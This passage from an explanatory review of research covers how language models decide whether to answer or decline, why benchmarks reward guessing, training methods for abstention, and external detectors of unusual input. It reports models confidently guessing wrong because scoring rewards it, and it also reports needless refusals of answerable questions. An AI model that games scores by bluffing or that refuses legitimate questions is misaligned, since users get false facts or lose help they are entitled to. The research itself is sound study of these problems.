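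Removing the abstention-promoting components should make models answer more often, but the results are less clear. On average, 17.1% of all test questions changed from a refusal to an answer, and 7.8% changed the other way. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini account for this difference. In the other eight models, the averages are 9.2% and 9.5%.

Removing the *commitment*-promoting components changed the response from a refusal to an answer on 31.7% of questions and from an answer to a refusal on 3.4%, although their name suggests that models should decline more often without them. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components carry the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, which is largely lost when they are removed. This is plausible, but it means that "commitment-promoting" describes them poorly.

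The method of selection may be responsible. It favours components whose contribution *differs* between answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that pushed every question towards an answer by the same amount would not be in the circuit, however strongly it pushed. The two cases for which Nguyen and colleagues publish detailed figures show how much this can matter. For each, they list the contributions of 20 components of the circuit, and the rest follows by subtraction:

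| Contribution to the margin | Question about multiple sclerosis, Llama 3.2 3B | Question about a parliament, Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed components, towards answering | +12.62 | +2.40 |
| Listed components, towards declining | −8.09 | −7.62 |
| Everything else | +3.41 | +6.59 |
| Margin | +7.94 | +1.37 |

In the first case, a single MLP in layer 19 contributed +8.27 and later layers did not cancel it, as the account predicts. In the second, the listed components clearly pushed towards declining, but the rest of the model outweighed them, so a weak correction within the circuit cannot fully explain that answer.

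Both questions were familiar, and the study counts the model's replies to both as failures. The first asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark labels this unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but the model replied that data sharing and patient engagement can help, as a doctor might. The second came with a passage stating that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and asked which party had many of its key figures return. The model replied that Labour's had not, which comes close to correcting the question.

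An unanswerable question can be about familiar things, as with the philosophical puzzles that Yin and colleagues used. Nguyen and colleagues restrict their claims to unanswerable questions, and it is untested whether the same components determine how a model responds to an invented name.

### A model that declines only late dates

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested models on 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the models' training cutoffs, 153 are about obscure facts from the same period, and 488 are about later events. One obscure question asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named somebody else.

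Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% of the questions correctly, declined 19% and gave wrong answers to 51%. All 147 refusals were on questions about later events. It declined none of the obscure questions and got about two-thirds of them wrong. Nearly every question about a later event names a year, and Kazei concludes that the year triggers the refusal, rather than uncertainty about the fact.

A probe on the model's hidden state just before its response began still predicted whether the model would decline or answer wrongly. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that saw only the question's text and category. Among later events alone, the advantage was 9.6 points, so the probe was picking up more than whether the date was late.

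Kazei then pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction. For 30 questions that the model had got wrong, a strong push made every response begin like a refusal, usually with "As", but only 30% of the responses became refusals. The rest gave an answer, for example by starting with "As of 2024" and then stating a false fact. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening words, without changing the hidden state, produced refusals at about the same rate. The direction therefore seems to control little beyond the opening words.

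Pushing the other way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. It did not reveal any hidden knowledge.

Kazei also looked for features in a sparse autoencoder and found one that was active in every refusal. Raising that feature alone made the model begin with refusal words. Kazei found no equivalent for wrong answers, where the strongest features reflected the topic and phrasing of the question. Kazei infers that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and needs a special trigger to refuse, which is the reverse of the account for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

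The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the studies established the default in different ways. The Anthropic researchers found "can't answer" features that ordinary chat prompts activate, while Kazei relied on Qwen's behaviour and on the absence of a feature for wrong answers. A model could have a constant push towards refusing and a stronger constant push towards answering. In Qwen, the refusal feature was also active in 49% of wrong answers, so the model often seems to have answered despite a push towards refusing, much as Nguyen and colleagues describe. Tracing Qwen with the Anthropic method would show whether refusal features are also active for ordinary questions with known answers.

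Still, models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly, while Qwen declined about a third. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, published in July 2026, 57 models each classified between 0.5% and 92% of invented microbes, although the prompt allowed them to reply that the species was unknown. Kazei suggests that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, determines whether a model answers or declines by default.

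### Why guessing pays

During pretraining, a model often has to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, consider facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of private individuals. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model with reasonably well-calibrated probabilities will state a false birthday at least about 20% of the time. The proof draws on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next item will be new. A model cannot work out an arbitrary fact that was not in its training data.

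Post-training could teach the model to decline in such cases, but most tests penalise it for doing so. Suppose that a right answer scores 1 and that a wrong answer and a refusal both score 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$$

which is better than the 0 for declining. The same holds for any chance above zero, so a model that aims for the highest score should never decline.

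Now suppose that each wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, a guess has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$. Declining is better when this is negative, that is, when

$$L > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the 10% guess, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, so declining is better when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a ninth of the reward for a right one. Rearranging the rule gives the confidence a model needs before it should answer, $p > L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

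Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then gave GPT-5 mini the same questions with an instruction to always make its best guess. The results, in per cent:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
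|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | Always guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5 mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The last row gives GPT-5 mini's results when it had to guess. It answered an additional 62% or so of all the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. Its guesses on the questions it would otherwise have declined were therefore right about 9% of the time, close to the 10% in the example above, so few of its refusals on this test withheld a right answer. The KGHaluBench study did not include a run in which models had to guess.

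Kalai and colleagues found the same conflict when they tried a simple way to reduce false answers. The model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers are inconsistent. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28, but it lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who wanted a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

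They therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question. When they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all four models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But the models still overestimated their chance of being right. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model's average score without the consistency check was negative, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

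This evidence shows that common tests favour guessing, but not how much of any particular model's guessing comes from its developer's attempts to do well on those tests. OpenAI, after all, released GPT-5 mini with a SimpleQA accuracy lower than its predecessor's.

### Teaching a model what to do with the unfamiliar

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that some training examples teach models to invent answers. If fine-tuning, a later round of training on specific examples, includes the birthday of someone the model has never read about, the model has no association to strengthen and cannot easily learn the date. It can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions generally look like and stating a plausible date. It then does the same when asked about another unfamiliar person.

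They tested this by training two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For one model, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the other, half were B and half were C. The more unfamiliar a new question was, the closer each model's answers came to the spread it had seen for unfamiliar questions in training. Both models still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions.

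If training examples determine what a model guesses, they can also teach it to decline. Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model answered familiar questions mostly correctly and declined more often as questions became less familiar. They also trained a control model with the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random. Its refusals did not depend on familiarity, which shows that the first model had learned when to decline as well as how often.

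They measured familiarity by counting the base model's wrong answers in 12 attempts. A famous person whose birthplace the model gets wrong therefore counts as "unfamiliar", so the model learned to respond to its own factual reliability at least as much as to what it had seen in training.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards, gave the same result. When a right answer scored 2 points and a wrong answer or a refusal scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When a refusal scored 0 instead, it declined to answer them. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' rule. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$, which is more than the 0 points for refusing only if $p$ is above 60%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so refusing scores better on average.

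Longer answers need more than a choice between answering and declining. For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues rewarded each true statement and penalised each false one, using a second model to judge them. That model can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so they trained it to give low scores when uncertain. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this method raised the share of true statements from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. The number of true statements did not fall, so the model had not just become less informative. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the model with ordinary fine-tuning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the new method mentioned only short films with puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

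All of these tests used new questions from the same collections as the training questions. Kang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of unfamiliar content, so the tests don't show whether a model that has learned to decline trivia questions will also decline questions on other topics, such as obscure diseases.

Llama 3 provides some indirect evidence about the effect of training. Kazei reports that Meta post-trained the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and that the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. For Llama 3.2 3B, a probe for correct answers kept about 81% of its advantage over a simple baseline when Kazei moved it between three collections of questions. For Qwen and Gemma, the advantage collapsed. Model size does not explain this, since a Qwen model larger than Llama did no better than the smaller Qwen model.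 But the families differ in many ways besides this training step. Llama's refusals may also have reduced the number of questions it answered correctly, since it got at most one of the 488 questions about later events right, compared with 95 for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Does the training carry over to new subjects?

The most encouraging result is that fine-tuning can improve a model's estimates of whether its answers are correct. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral gave poor estimates when prompted for their confidence. They then had the models answer questions, graded the answers and fine-tuned the models to predict which ones were correct, training only a small number of added weights. About a thousand graded answers were enough to beat the other methods they tried, and they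 report that the estimates remained useful on types of question not included in the training. In one comparison, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones averaged 0.72 over six models, which leaves many errors undetected.

This training teaches a model to estimate whether its answer is right, but does not itself make the model decline to answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that a model can also learn to estimate whether *another* model's answers are right, without access to that model's internal states. A good estimate may therefore come largely from judging how hard a question is and how plausible the answer looks, rather than from self-knowledge. Ji and colleagues' finding that Mistral's hidden states predict Llama 2's errors also supports this. Such general judgement might carry over to new subjects better than a record of what one model has read, but it could fail to flag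 an easy-looking question about a person who never existed.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can undo earlier training. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, because the reward favours a definite answer. Adding artificial maths problems to the training data that were unsolvable, perhaps because a necessary number was missing, reduced this effect.

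Several later methods train models with a reward for declining to answer. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model can stop at any point in its reasoning and receive a fixed reward between 0 and 1 for abstaining, which serves the same purpose as the penalty in Kalai and colleagues' rule. Raising the reward makes the model abstain more often, so the developer can choose the rate, but this does not guarantee that the model abstains on the right questions.

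*TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward according to the model's attempts during training. It brings models with 8 billion parameters closer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on unanswerable questions. However, success varies widely between tests. Some models in the published results caught every unanswerable question in one test and fewer than half in another, so an average over such tests is weak evidence of how a model will do on a new one.

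The choice of test can also hide the problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to decline to answer and explain what is missing, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the artificial maths problems. The fine-tuning examples came from AbstentionBench, so a better score on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the model can recognise other kinds of unanswerable question.

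Nguyen and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small separate network to decide whether the model should answer, using the contributions of the components in the Commit-Abstain Circuit. On average, the network made the right decision for 81% of questions, compared with 69% when the sign of the margin was used to decide. A network that used the same number of components from outside the circuit also scored 69%, so the choice of components matters.

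This gain came mainly from fewer needless refusals. The share of answerable questions that the models declined fell from 32% to 13%. The network did much less to prevent the unsupported answers that had motivated the study. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, so the published accuracies imply that the models still answered about 25% of these, down from about 30%.

Without further training, the network also improved decisions on two other collections of questions, from 87% to 92% correct on HotpotQA and from 67% to 76% on SelfAware. SelfAware is Yin and colleagues' set of questions without settled answers, and one of the three training collections contains very similar questions. This is evidence that the method works on new questions, but not evidence that it works on invented names or events after the cutoff.

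Methods that teach a model to write refusals have had less favourable results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that this training transfers poorly to new domains and other models, and that later fine-tuning can erode the ability to abstain. A company that fine-tunes a model for legal or medical work may therefore weaken its refusals unintentionally, and would need to retest them.

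## How do external detectors recognise unfamiliar input, and when do they fail?

A company that does not trust its chatbot to refuse unfamiliar messages can add an external detector without changing the chatbot's weights. The detector scores how unusual each message is before it reaches the chatbot, and the company can then reject unusual messages or pass them to a person.

Many external detectors read the model's hidden states, as probes do, but most need no labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs. They learn only from a reference set of normal inputs and flag whatever differs from it. This suits a bank that has kept a year of customer messages but cannot predict what a strange message will look like. But the reference set doesn't show which differences matter, so the detector's designer has to decide what counts as different.

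### Why the most probable text can be unusual

The simplest detector uses the probability that a language model gives to the text. *Perplexity* is the exponential of $L(x)$, the average loss per token that membership inference uses:

$$\text{PP}(x) = e^{L(x)}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Garbled spelling usually has a high perplexity, so a detector could flag high-perplexity text as unfamiliar and treat low-perplexity text as familiar.

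The second half of that rule fails for a biased coin. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, with a 90% chance of heads each time. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences and only one with all heads, so 97% of the time the coin gives between 84 and 96 heads. Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect a different coin, but a perplexity detector would rate that sequence as the most normal of all, because its perplexity is 1.11 per toss, compared with 1.38 for a sequence with 90 heads.

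Information theory describes the ordinary runs as the *typical set*. If $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$ per symbol, a run of $n$ symbols is typical when

$$\Bigl| -\frac{1}{n}\log p(x) - H \Bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. For this coin $H$ is 0.33, and the run of 100 heads has a value of only 0.11. In text, the nearest equivalent may be a message that repeats one sentence a hundred times. After the first few copies a language model predicts the rest almost perfectly, so the perplexity is very low, though no bank customer writes like that.

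Image models can fail in the same way. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then measured the likelihood it assigned to photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more probable image, new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers, which the model had never trained on. Two other kinds of model also assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood, including one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text. A model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles. For a simplified model, the researchers could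 explain the gap by where the two sets of images lie, how much they vary and how the model's density curves. Plain images close to the centre of the distribution can have a higher density than the more varied training images around them.

The same group proposed a remedy in its next paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). They pointed out that the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything resembling a house number, even though it gives house numbers a high likelihood. Their test estimates $H$ from the training data and flags inputs whose average loss is too far from it in *either* direction, so it would catch both 100 heads and 100 tails. But a sonnet with the same average loss as an ordinary bank message would pass. The test also gave very different results for the same two sets of images with different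 models. Typicality may not be the whole explanation, since Choi and colleagues had considered it and decided that it was not a crucial factor.

Language models have the same weakness. Saghir found that perplexity ranked spam as more normal than genuine text messages, with an AUROC of 0.30, perhaps because spam follows set formulas. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) gave a summarising model fine-tuned on BBC articles other articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The perplexity of its summaries separated these from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.42, again worse than chance. Earlier researchers had noticed that such a model often summarises a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like that probably has a low perplexity, so the detector would accept these failed summaries. More generally, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that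 if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that it fails to predict correctly.

Perplexity also depends on how rare the words are. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) compared people's ratings of the novelty of 15,155 words used as metaphors with each word's *surprisal*, which is its contribution to the loss. Surprisal from the smallest of eight models correlated with the ratings at 0.45, and the correlations for larger models were lower. The word's rarity in general English, which ignores the sentence, correlated at 0.66. Early in the smallest model's training, surprisal had correlated with the ratings at 0.62, but it was then almost a measure of word frequency, with a correlation of up to 0.95 between the two. A perplexity detector may therefore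 rate a routine paragraph of medical jargon as stranger than a question about "Turquoise Submarine", whose words are all common.

### Distance from the reference set

A second family of detectors ignores the probability of the words and measures where an input lies among the model's hidden states. The detector first turns each input into a single list of numbers $z$, usually by averaging the hidden states of its tokens. From the reference inputs it calculates the average $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, and then scores a new input by its squared *Mahalanobis distance*:

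$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (z-\mu), \qquad \Sigma_{jk} = \text{reference mean of } (z_j-\mu_j)(z_k-\mu_k)$$

The covariance describes how much the reference inputs vary in each direction and which numbers rise and fall together. Dividing by it makes a deviation count for less in directions where the reference inputs vary more. Suppose that $z$ has two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. An input 5 away from the average on the first number scores 25/100, or 0.25, while an input 5 away on the second scores 25. The small constant $\lambda$, added to every variance, prevents enormous scores in directions where the reference inputs hardly vary.

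Older versions of this method needed labels because they calculated a separate average for each class, such as each dog breed, and took the distance to the nearest one. A detector that uses a single average can fail if the reference inputs form separate clusters. If half of a bank's messages are about mortgages and half about lost cards, the average lies between the two groups, where there may be no messages, and a strange message there would get a very low score. *Nearest-neighbour* detectors avoid this by measuring the distance to the closest reference inputs, often the average over the nearest ten. But they have to keep the reference inputs, and the result depends on how densely those inputs cover what is normal.

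Mahalanobis distance is also closely related to likelihood. If the reference inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the score is twice the negative log-likelihood plus a constant. An input exactly at the centre scores 0 and counts as perfectly normal, even though in a thousand dimensions almost no reference inputs are near the centre. They lie in a thin shell around it, for the same reason that almost no runs of the coin are all heads.

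### Slope and curvature

A third kind of detector applies the idea of typicality locally. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, introduced it for images and robot control. It uses two properties of the reference distribution at a given point. One is the *score* $s$, which is the slope of the log-density, and the other is the curvature $\kappa$, which measures how quickly that slope changes. Averaged over the whole distribution, the squared slope equals the curvature, so the ratio

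$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}$$

should be close to 1 at a typical point. For a bell-shaped cloud in $d$ dimensions, where each number has variance $\sigma^2$, the ratio is $\lVert z-\mu \rVert^2 / (d\sigma^2)$. This is about 1 on the shell where nearly all the points lie, 4 at twice that distance and 0 at the centre. In this simple case, $T$ is just the Mahalanobis distance divided by $d$, and the only improvement is that the detector flags values that are too low as well as too high. The methods can differ more when the distribution has an irregular shape, because slope and curvature depend on the area around the point and not on one overall average.

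The density of real hidden states has no known formula, so the detector estimates its slope with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from the reference points. The network's corrections point in the direction in which the density rises. The detector gets the curvature by moving a point slightly and measuring how the correction changes. The value of $T$ for normal inputs varies between datasets and models, so the detector also records which values are common in the reference set and flags inputs with uncommon ones.

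### Do stronger models make detection easier?

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, a version of the score-curvature method that works on hidden states. Both detectors ran without labels or fine-tuning of the models on 59 model-task pairs, 51 with images and 8 with text.

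The text tasks were CLINC150, where the reference set is requests that a virtual assistant can handle and the unusual inputs are requests outside its scope, and SST, where the reference set is sentences from film reviews and the unusual inputs come from other collections. The models were BERT, an older language model from Google, and three sizes of Qwen3. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
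|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

Barkley and colleagues conclude that as models get stronger, detection improves and the choice of detector matters less. On film reviews, the gap between the two detectors shrank from 0.175 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.002 in the largest. On CLINC150, the Qwen3 models showed hardly any gap to begin with, so the evidence for a shrinking gap on text comes from one task. Detection clearly improves with model size on CLINC150, but on film reviews Mahalanobis distance worked best with BERT, the oldest model.

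The image results are stronger evidence. On a difficult test with similar-looking photographs, the average gap fell from 0.093 to 0.037 to 0.005 across three sizes of the image model DINOv3, while the average AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.71 to 0.89. Using hidden states also solved the house-number problem. With CIFAR-10 as the reference set, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.09 for a diffusion model's likelihood score, 0.87 for the typicality test, and 0.98 for Mahalanobis distance in the largest DINOv3 model. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of different subjects, likelihood and the typicality test were close to chance at 0.52 and 0.55, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.97.

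In all of these tests, the reference set comes from a task rather than the model's pretraining data, so the unusual inputs may be as familiar to the model as the sonnet sent to the bank. The results show that a strong model's hidden states make it easy to tell one kind of text from another, which is useful to a company with a narrow product. They are not evidence that the states mark what the model has never trained on, since a model trained on more text about every subject might well separate subjects better for that reason.

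The detector is fast because it can reuse the hidden states that a chatbot has to compute anyway when it processes the prompt. ReSCOPED's extra network has about 8 million parameters, takes two minutes to train and adds 5.4 milliseconds per request with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Mahalanobis distance needs no extra network and was just as accurate with that model.

### What averaging hides

Averaging the hidden states of a text can erase what makes it unusual. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts in which each token's hidden state is a pair of numbers. In normal texts, one token is near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unusual texts, the tokens are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average cannot tell them apart, even though every token of an unusual text is far from where normal tokens lie.

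Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a direction $w$ from the reference set and gives more weight to tokens $z_t$ that match it:

$$\bar z = \sum_t a_t z_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_s}}$$

With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the tokens' matches with $w$ in a normal text are 2 and −2, so the first token receives 98% of the weight and the weighted match is 1.93. In an unusual text, both matches are 0, so the weighted match is also 0. AP-OOD does this with many directions at once and adds up the squared differences between the input and the reference set. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives every token the same weight and turns the method back into Mahalanobis distance.

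Hofmann and colleagues measured how many unusual inputs a detector misses when its threshold falsely flags 5% of normal ones. For a model that summarises BBC articles, they took the unusual inputs from Reddit posts, casual chats and two other news collections. On average, Mahalanobis distance missed 40% of these, the best earlier method missed 28%, and AP-OOD missed under 5%. The difference was largest for CNN and Daily Mail articles, where Mahalanobis distance missed 92% and AP-OOD missed 13%.

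AP-OOD helped much less with a model that translates English into French. It missed 70% of the unusual inputs, compared with 77% for perplexity, the best earlier method. Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity works better for translation than for summarisation because a sentence has fewer acceptable translations than an article has acceptable summaries. A model summarising a familiar article can still be uncertain about the next word, so uncertainty is a better sign of unusual input in translation.

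The translation test also bears more directly on what a model has trained on. The summariser was trained on much besides BBC articles before its fine-tuning, but the translation model was trained only on the collection that supplied the reference set. Its unusual inputs were therefore missing from all its training data, not just from its fine-tuning data, and detection was far worse. This result comes from one small model, and some of the unusual collections, such as news articles from 2014, may closely resemble its training data. The test is hard to set up for large language models because their training data are secret. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that the data cover almost everything and that training in several stages leaves it unclear which distribution should count as normal.

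### A detector that measured length

A detector's good AUROC may have little to do with what the texts are about. Saghir compared four detectors on the hidden states of Qwen3 0.6B, using spam among ordinary text messages and *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) among ordinary prompts. The unusual texts were much longer than the ordinary ones, with 2.3 times as many tokens for spam and 3.3 times as many for jailbreaks.

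To remove this clue, Saghir sorted the texts into ten groups by length and drew equal numbers of normal and unusual texts from each group. The detectors and their scores stayed the same.

| Detector | Spam, all lengths | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all lengths | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
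| Trajectory radius | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

Input-D²H scores a text by how widely its tokens' hidden states spread out and how far they drift between layers. It was the best detector of spam before length matching but little better than chance afterwards. Input-TV, which measures how unevenly a text's distance from the reference set changes from layer to layer, rose from near chance to 0.805 after matching, so differences in length can also hide a useful signal.

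Matching discards texts that have no counterpart of similar length. Only 30% of the spam test's messages remained, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. The drop from 0.919 to 0.530 is therefore strong evidence that Input-D²H does not work on spam of ordinary length, but it does not prove that length alone produced the original score. A bank that wanted to catch spam by its length could do so by counting words.

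The same caution applies to CLINC150. Barkley and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.86 with the smallest Qwen3 model. Saghir matched the texts by word count and got 0.67 with a nearest-neighbour detector on the same model. The two tests also used different detectors and reference inputs (Saghir used at most 500), so length may explain only part of the gap or none of it.

### When the unusual group looks more normal

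Matching for length left another problem. Trajectory radius, the last detector in the table, summarises each text by nine numbers that describe how the hidden states change from layer to layer, and takes the Mahalanobis distance from the reference set. For hateful tweets among ordinary ones, its AUROC on new texts was 0.444, so it tended to rank the hateful tweets as more normal. The nine numbers did contain useful information, since a simple classifier with access to labels scored 0.644 on the same tweets. Saghir found the same pattern in toxic messages to chatbots, toxic comments on news sites and ironic tweets:

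| Unusual group | AUROC, classifier with labels | AUROC, distance | 95% interval for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chatbot messages | 0.656 | 0.457 | 0.374–0.540 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.644 | 0.444 | 0.405–0.492 |
| Toxic news comments | 0.555 | 0.467 | 0.448–0.487 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.614 | 0.435 | 0.396–0.474 |

It would be natural to guess that the toxic texts lie closer to the centre of the reference set. In fact, the average toxic text lies further from it than the average normal text does. What reverses the ranking is that the toxic texts resemble one another more. For any group of points, the mean squared distance from a reference centre $\mu$ is the sum of two parts. In one dimension, for a group with average $\nu$,

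$$\text{mean of } (z-\mu)^2 = (\nu-\mu)^2 + \text{variance of the group}$$

Suppose the normal group has centre 0 and variance 1, and the unusual group has centre 0.6 and variance 0.25. The normal group's mean squared distance from a reference centre at 0 is 0 + 1 = 1, and the unusual group's is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. The unusual group is centred further from 0, but it is so compact that its members are closer to 0 on average than the normal ones.

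If both groups are bell-shaped, a detector that flags large distances has an AUROC of about 0.45 in this example, close to the real results. A classifier that had learned from labels to flag high values of $z$ would score about 0.70 with the same numbers. The distance detector does worse because it ignores the direction in which the unusual group has moved.

Saghir tested this explanation by rescaling the unusual points around their own centre until they varied as much as the normal points. This raised the AUROC from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic chatbot messages and from 0.444 to 0.545 for hateful tweets. Spam varies more than ordinary messages, so the same adjustment pulled its points together and lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. Spread therefore affects the ranking, but the adjustment can't be used to fix the detector because it requires knowing which inputs are unusual.

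Typicality looks like a better remedy because it would flag unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones. Saghir tried a simple version, scoring each input by how rare its distance is in the reference set. This raised the AUROC for hateful tweets from 0.406 to 0.494, which removes the reversal but is still no better than chance. It also lowered the AUROC for spam from 0.831 to 0.691. The moderately small distances found in compact groups may not be rare enough to stand out.

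These reversals are small and not universal. In ten other collections that Saghir had already processed, the distance score beat chance in five and gave no clear result in the rest. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Other detectors produced larger reversals, and a detector that works very well on one kind of unusual input can be worse than guessing on another. A nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.92 to 0.93 on spam and on sports news among world news, but 0.34 on toxic chatbot messages. Perplexity showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.59 on the toxic messages and 0.30 on spam.

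Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70. For measures of neuron activity in the Bielik models, Brzezinka reported whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. This is a fair way to show that two groups differ, but the user of a detector has to decide which end of the scale to flag before any unusual inputs arrive. When Saghir used separate labelled examples to choose the direction, the average AUROC over four tasks rose only from 0.575 to 0.625, and the method then required labels.

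### Setting up a detector

A bank first has to choose a reference set. If it used a year of genuine customer messages, the detector would flag the sonnet, but also a reasonable question about a new product that no customer had asked about. It would miss a question about an invented mortgage scheme that was worded like an ordinary mortgage question, even though the chatbot would have no facts to answer it with. To catch that question, the bank would need to check what information the model has.

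The bank also has to decide in advance whether high or low scores count as unusual, and choose a threshold. It can do both without any unusual examples, for instance by flagging every message that scores above 99% of the reference messages, the level that Barkley and colleagues mark in their demonstration. If 10 messages in 1,000 are unusual, this produces about 10 false flags. It may catch anywhere from 0 to 10 of the unusual messages, and the bank can't tell how many from the reference set.

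Only a test on several kinds of unusual message can show whether the detector works, because success with spam does not carry over to toxic messages. The bank should compare the detector with a rule that only counts words, then repeat the test using normal and unusual messages of similar length. If the detector's advantage disappears, the word-count rule is the better choice because it needs less computation. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to flag ordinary messages ahead of unusual ones.

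## Which does better on the same inputs: self-report, probe or external detector?

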